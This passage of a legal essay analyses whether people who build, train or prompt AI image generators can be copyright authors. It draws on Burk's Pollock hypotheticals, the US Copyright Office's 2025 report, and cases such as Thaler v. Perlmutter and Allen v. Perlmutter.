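In View 21, Pollock taught an assistant his methods and criteria, but this gave him no share in the authorship of the assistant's painting. The computer scientist does something similar by showing the system examples and adjusting how it learns from them. Burk can answer that the assistant made creative choices of his own, which displaced Pollock's claim, while a neural network makes none that the law recognises. That rules out the network as a rival author, but it does not show that the scientist's own choices went beyond method. The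 scientist's claim is easier to accept if the scientist picked the training pictures for a visual effect and rejected outputs that lacked it. Burk leaves room for doubt, since he says only that the author, if there is one, will be among the people close enough to the output.

### Outputs that nobody foresaw

Burk calls the form of the new picture an "emergent" property of the system and says that happy surprises are common in art. Boyden gives surprise more weight than Burk does. He defines emergent works as those whose creative elements arise largely from running a program and cannot be traced directly to a person. For computer-generated works, he would ask whether the person claiming copyright could have predicted the content with reasonable specificity, and would require that person to prove that the output foreseeably carried a meaning they wanted to convey. Works that fail this test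 may have no author. Boyden sees little harm in this, because the programmer already has copyright in the program and can control access to it by licence.

It is hard to decide how specific the prediction must be. The Pollock of View 16 can predict a spattered canvas but not where any drop will land. If that is enough, the computer scientist who predicts "something like a Pollock" probably passes too, and the test excludes very little. If the prediction must be more specific, Pollock loses authorship of the machine's spatters but keeps authorship of identical ones he flung by hand, because Boyden proposes the test only for computers. Burk's approach at least treats the machine-made and hand-flung spatters alike.

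Ginsburg and Budiardjo do not require an author who planned the whole process to foresee the result. They cite Abraham Zapruder, who set out to make a home movie of President Kennedy's motorcade and recorded the president's assassination. The court did not question that Zapruder was the film's author. But when a second person contributes creatively, Ginsburg and Budiardjo ask whether the machine's designer could have foreseen that contribution. If not, the designer is not the sole author.

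By Ginsburg and Budiardjo's reasoning, the computer scientist in View 36 is the author of every picture the system makes, including the ones that surprise him. But that result depends on Burk's assumption that one person does all the work. Burk makes it "for simplicity's sake" and acknowledges that an AI system's designer, programmer, trainer and user may all be different people. A team of computer scientists and art historians made The Next Rembrandt itself. Ginsburg and Budiardjo regard the team's members as the picture's authors together, because they collaborated and between them decided both what the picture would show and how the machine would make it. When the designer and the user are strangers, the two scholars think the output may have no author.

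## Is a person who prompts an image generator an author?

In View 32, a friend describes a scene to Pollock, and he paints it. A prompt, the text or other input that a user gives an AI system to get an output, looks much like the friend's description. By the reasoning of View 21, where Pollock teaches an assistant his methods, the friend supplied an idea and Pollock supplied the expression, so Pollock alone is the author. Burk did not discuss prompting, so any answer drawn from his Views is an inference.

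The friend who describes a painting to Pollock loses the claim of authorship to him. Someone who types the same description into an image generator has no competing author, because a machine is never an author. But if the description was only an idea when Pollock heard it, typing it does not make it more than an idea. The user has a better argument in View 16, where Pollock is the author of whatever his random machine sprays, although nobody chose the pattern.

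### Developer, trainer and user

But in View 16, as in View 36, one person did everything. With a commercial generator such as Midjourney, one group writes the software, the same group or another chooses its training images, and a stranger types the prompt.

The developer intends the system to produce pictures but has no particular picture in mind and will probably never see this one. By Burk's reasoning, the developer has supplied a method, as Pollock did in View 21. Whoever chose the training pictures has a better claim to authorship if they chose them for a visual effect, but a collection meant to serve every taste determines little about any one output.

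Under View 23, a person who merely starts a machine that someone else has set up is not an author. This rules out the user, even though the user is closest in time to the picture and is the only one who wanted it. It does not make the developer the author, because the developer, unlike the assistant in that View, made no choices for this particular picture.

The developer and the user of an image generator can't easily claim joint authorship either. Burk notes that each joint author must contribute expression that could be copyrighted on its own, and that both must intend to combine their contributions into one work. A developer and a user who have never met will rarely have that intent. Burk's approach therefore probably leaves the output of a short prompt without an author.

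### Why the Copyright Office thinks prompts are not enough

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 2* (2025), the government's fullest answer to this question, concludes that prompts alone did not give users enough control to make them authors, at least with the technology then generally available. The Office reached this conclusion after receiving more than 10,000 public comments, about half of them on whether AI outputs can have copyright. Its position matters because it decides which works to register, and American owners need registration to enforce their rights in court.

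The Copyright Office illustrated this by asking Google's Gemini for a professional photograph of a cat wearing glasses and a robe, reading the Sunday paper and smoking a pipe, with instructions about fog, lighting, framing and detailed wood. The image included the cat and the pipe but not the detailed wood. Gemini generated the cat's breed, colouring, pose and expression without instructions, and also gave the cat a human hand to hold the newspaper. When the Office ran the same prompt again, it got a very different cat.

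The example shows how much one fairly long prompt can leave open. The second cat adds less to the argument than the Office supposes, because Midjourney users can get nearly identical pictures each time by fixing the "seed", the number that starts the generating process. Fixing the seed doesn't mean the user has decided anything more about the cat, and Pollock could never have repeated a splash. How much the prompt leaves open counts against the user, whether or not the machine fills it in the same way twice.

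The Office compares prompting to commissioning a work from an artist. In *Community for Creative Non-Violence v. Reid* (1989), a nonprofit organisation conceived a sculpture and asked an artist to make it. The Supreme Court described an author as the person who translates an idea into fixed, tangible expression, and the artist qualified. The Office reads the appeals court's decision in the same case to mean that even detailed suggestions from the organisation were unprotectable ideas and did not make it a joint author.

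In *Andrien v. Southern Ocean County Chamber of Commerce* (1991), a customer had assembled a collection of maps and told a printer in detail how to rescale and reletter them. A federal appeals court accepted that he could be the author because the printer had not changed the substance of his expression. The court limited this to cases where the other person's work is "rote or mechanical transcription".

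The two decisions match Burk's examples of assistants reasonably well. Andrien's printer resembles the assistant in View 20, who follows instructions for every brush stroke, and the sculptor resembles the assistant in View 21, who makes his own choices. The Office treats image generators like the sculptor, though it allows that they might someday follow instructions closely enough to be treated like the printer.

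### Does it help to keep trying?

Many users keep changing a few words of their prompt and looking at the new pictures until they are satisfied. The U.S. Copyright Office calls this "re-rolling" the dice. It gives the user more pictures to choose from but no more control over any of them. The effort does not help the user's claim to authorship either, because hard work has not counted toward originality since *Feist*.

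The Evangelical Christian Publishers Association had told the Office that such a user is no different from an artist who keeps dabbing paint on a canvas until the image matches the artist's vision. Similarly, according to a commentary in the National Law Review, many artists, such as Pollock, incorporate small random acts into their pictures. But each dab adds to a picture that the painter has already partly settled, while a new prompt may replace the last picture entirely. The comparison is much better when the user can keep most of a picture and change one part of it.

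The Office responded directly to the commenters who cited Pollock. It wrote that he controlled the colours, the number of layers, the depth of texture and the placement of each addition, and that he used his own body to carry out these choices. Burk could accept most of that list, but bodily movement cannot be essential to his account, because his Pollock remains the author when the wind, a timer or an obedient assistant moves the paint. It cannot be essential for the Office either, because the Office accepts that a nature photographer may have copyright in pictures from a stationary camera.

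Under both approaches, unpredictability does not rule out authorship. The Office says that the issue is the degree of human control, not whether anyone could have predicted the result. The approaches seem to differ on when a person must exercise that control. The Office wants the user to determine the expressive elements as the picture forms, and treats choosing afterwards as mere acceptance. An artist can also exercise Burk's "decisional authority" after the paint has landed, so someone who rejects hundreds of generated pictures and keeps one might seem to have that authority.

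But decisional authority must mean more than a veto. The armed intruder in View 9 could presumably make Pollock keep painting until the intruder liked the result, but Burk would not call the intruder an author for that. In View 24, Pollock runs a studio of apprentices, and merely signing their work does not make him its author. A user who only writes a one-sentence prompt and accepts the resulting image would probably fail both Burk's test and the Copyright Office's.

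### Applicants who credit a machine or a spirit

An American court first ruled on an AI-generated picture in 2023, in a case that raised an unusually easy question. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, had applied to register *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, listing his own system, the "Creativity Machine", as its author and stating that an algorithm had created the picture autonomously. The Copyright Office refused, and a federal trial court upheld the refusal, relying on Thaler's statement that he had played no role in using the system to generate the picture.

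In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington agreed. It held that the Copyright Act itself requires a human author, because many of its provisions make sense only if authors are people. For instance, the length of copyright generally depends on when the author dies, and some rights pass to the author's surviving spouse or children. The Supreme Court declined to review the case on 2 March 2026, according to *Supreme Court Lets Stand Ruling That Bars AI Copyright* (Mills, 2026).

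The court reached Burk's conclusion that a machine is never an author, but it did so by interpreting the statute rather than tracing causes. It did not decide whether Thaler himself could have been the author. Under View 16's reasoning, he might have been if he built the machine and set it running in order to make a picture.

In View 30, a court might hold Pollock to his story of a higher power, which suggests why Thaler could still lose. *Urantia Foundation v. Maaherra* (1997) concerned a similar claim about a book credited to celestial beings. A federal appeals court required "some element of human creativity" and found it only in the way people had compiled the messages. Thaler had claimed no such contribution, so the judges in his case had no narrower human contribution to protect. An applicant who claimed to have directed the same machine would at least have raised a harder question.

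### Jason Allen's 624 prompts

In September 2022, Jason Allen applied to register *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, a picture that had won a state art competition. He named himself as sole author and did not mention AI. The Copyright Office learned that he had used Midjourney after the picture attracted national press coverage.

The U.S. Copyright Office set out its case against Allen in January 2026, in *Defendants’ Response to Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment*. By Allen's account, he entered prompts at least 624 times, and each time Midjourney returned a grid of four pictures. He chose one, asked for variations on it, and accepted one of the four that came back. He then touched it up in Photoshop and enlarged it with other software. He would not disclose the prompts, and compared disclosing them to explaining a magic trick.

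Allen could probably have registered his own changes. The Office offered to consider registering them if he disclaimed the part that Midjourney had generated, but he declined. The lawsuit, *Allen v. Perlmutter*, therefore concerns his claim to the whole picture. It was still undecided in July 2026.

Allen argues that photographers also use machines and that copyright protects even lucky photographs. He cites research suggesting that Sarony left the staging and the camera to assistants. The government agrees that neither a machine nor an element of luck prevents authorship, but it sees nothing in Allen's description of his prompts equivalent to posing a sitter and arranging the light. Allen said that his prompts covered such matters as the subject, tone, colours, composition and style. These overlap with the choices that Sarony made, but listing "composition" does not show what, if anything,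 Allen decided about it. The prompts themselves were his best evidence, and he kept them secret.

Nobody outside Allen's side of the case has seen his prompts, so the government relies on Midjourney's own documentation. In it, Midjourney tells users to keep prompts short and warns that anything they leave out "will be randomized" and that a request for a party with no cake will probably produce a cake. One prompt in the record, for a celadon owl pitcher, produced twelve pitchers that differed in shape, shade and the colour of the owl's eyes. This is good evidence about short prompts but is less informative about Allen's.

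The government also points out that photographers do not own everything in their pictures. In *Harney v. Sony Pictures Television* (2013), a federal appeals court held that a photographer's copyright did not cover a child's piggyback pose on her father's shoulders, their clothes, or the church and blue sky behind them. So even if Allen's comparison with photography succeeds, he might get rights in only some features of his picture.

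### Can Allen adopt what Midjourney made?

Allen also argues that he can claim Midjourney's output as his own by adopting it, just as the mezzotint case lets an engraver claim an accidental line. The U.S. Copyright Office replies that the judge's remarks were dicta and concerned changes made by the engraver's own hand. In its view, the remarks do not allow someone to become the author of another's expression by approving it.

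The word "another" is odd here, because the government insists that Midjourney is not an author, and Burk denies that a painting machine can generate original expression under any conditions. If so, Allen is not taking anybody's expression. The government has a better argument in how much he wants to adopt, since nearly all of the picture's form came from random visual noise and a trained model. Burk also distinguishes accidental details from an accidental whole in View 14, where he does not credit Pollock with what the jammed machine produced. But Midjourney worked as intended, like the random machine of View 16, and Burk credits Pollock with the whole canvas in that case.

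Allen concedes that picking up a shell on a beach may not make him its owner, and the government quotes the concession against him. But the shell, like Burk's curiously shaped stone, existed before anyone chose it, while Allen's picture did not exist until he asked for it. At one stage his choice also affected the later images, because Midjourney made the final four variations from a picture he had selected. The government says he could only accept or reject an entire image at each stage, which is true of the plain prompts but understates the effect of choosing a picture for Midjourney to vary.

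Even so, the variations followed the selected picture's overall style and composition, which Midjourney had largely supplied. Under Burk's approach, Allen has general intent and a causal link to the picture, but he lacks evidence that he decided much of its form. If his undisclosed prompts were as vague as his summary of them, he is closer to the friend in View 32 than to the builder in View 16.

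A ruling may not settle the matter. The government asks the court to defer to the Office's findings about how Midjourney works, so it could win because those findings were reasonable. If Allen wins, the government says, the court can only send the application back to be reconsidered. The case also concerns a 2022 system. In a footnote, the government sets aside models released from early 2025 onwards that let users edit a picture repeatedly in plain English. The comparison with a painter's accumulating dabs is most persuasive for these newer models.

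### One picture, step by step

Suppose a user asks an image generator for a red fishing boat on a frozen lake at dawn, seen from above. She picks one of four pictures, removes stray specks, and paints in a woman holding a lantern.

| Step | The Copyright Office's approach | What the Views suggest |
|---|---|---|
| She writes the prompt | It conveys an idea and does not make her an author | It shows general intent, but is an idea like the friend's in View 32 |
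| She picks one of four pictures | Choosing a single output is not authorship | She adopts a picture she helped to cause, but has decided little of its form |
| She removes the specks | Probably too slight a change to protect | Too slight, like Pollock's small corrections to an apprentice's work in View 24 |
| She paints in the woman | She is the author of what she added | She is the author of what she added |

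Under both approaches, she can probably stop others from copying her woman with the lantern, but not the boat or the lake. In a closer case, the two approaches might diverge on the second row, because only Burk gives much weight to the maker's acceptance of chance effects.

Her position changes if she uses the software to mark a patch of ice and asks the generator to put a woman there. She has decided where the figure goes, though not what it looks like. The U.S. Copyright Office says that such tools can give a user control over the selection and placement of elements, and that whether the result is original enough depends on the case.

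The answer changes again if she draws the boat herself and has the system render it realistically. The Office registered *Rose Enigma* on this basis. The artist, Kris Kashtanova, had supplied a hand-drawn mask with roses, and its outlines and leaves remained visible in the output. The registration covers the drawing as it appears in the output, but not the realistic lips and shadows that the system added. Burk's separation of the two causal chains explains the result well, because the machine produced every pixel but the arrangement of the stems comes from Kashtanova's drawing.

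### The case for the prompter

Law professors Pamela Samuelson, Christopher Jon Sprigman and Matthew Sag told the U.S. Copyright Office that a sufficiently detailed prompt should make its writer the author if the output reflects the writer's original conception. The Office accepts that a prompt can contain expression but replies that the system still controls how that expression turns into a picture. Critics can fairly suspect a double standard, because a photographer with a stationary camera doesn't control which animal walks past or how it stands. The Office answers that the photographer chose the angle, location, speed and exposure. That is a good answer to someone who typed six words, but a weaker one to someone who specified the viewpoint, the light and the position of every figure and got a picture that matched.

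In November 2023, the Beijing Internet Court held that a man who had used Stable Diffusion, another image generator, was the author of the resulting picture. The court found that his selection of more than 150 prompts and his later adjustments showed his intellectual achievement and personal expression. Because the court counted the adjustments as well as the prompts, its ruling does not show that prompts alone would have been enough. Like American courts, it started from the premise that an author must be human, so the disagreement is about how much a person must decide. The decision does not bind other Chinese courts.

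Japanese guidelines from 2024 also treat the number of attempts and the user's selection among outputs as relevant, while the US Copyright Office regards repeated attempts as mere effort. British law has a rule, older than image generators, for computer-generated works with no human author. The author is deemed to be whoever made the arrangements necessary for the work's creation, and the work is protected for 50 years. The rule would protect many pictures that Burk would leave in the public domain, but how it applies to AI is unclear, and a court would still have to decide whether the developer or the user had made the arrangements.
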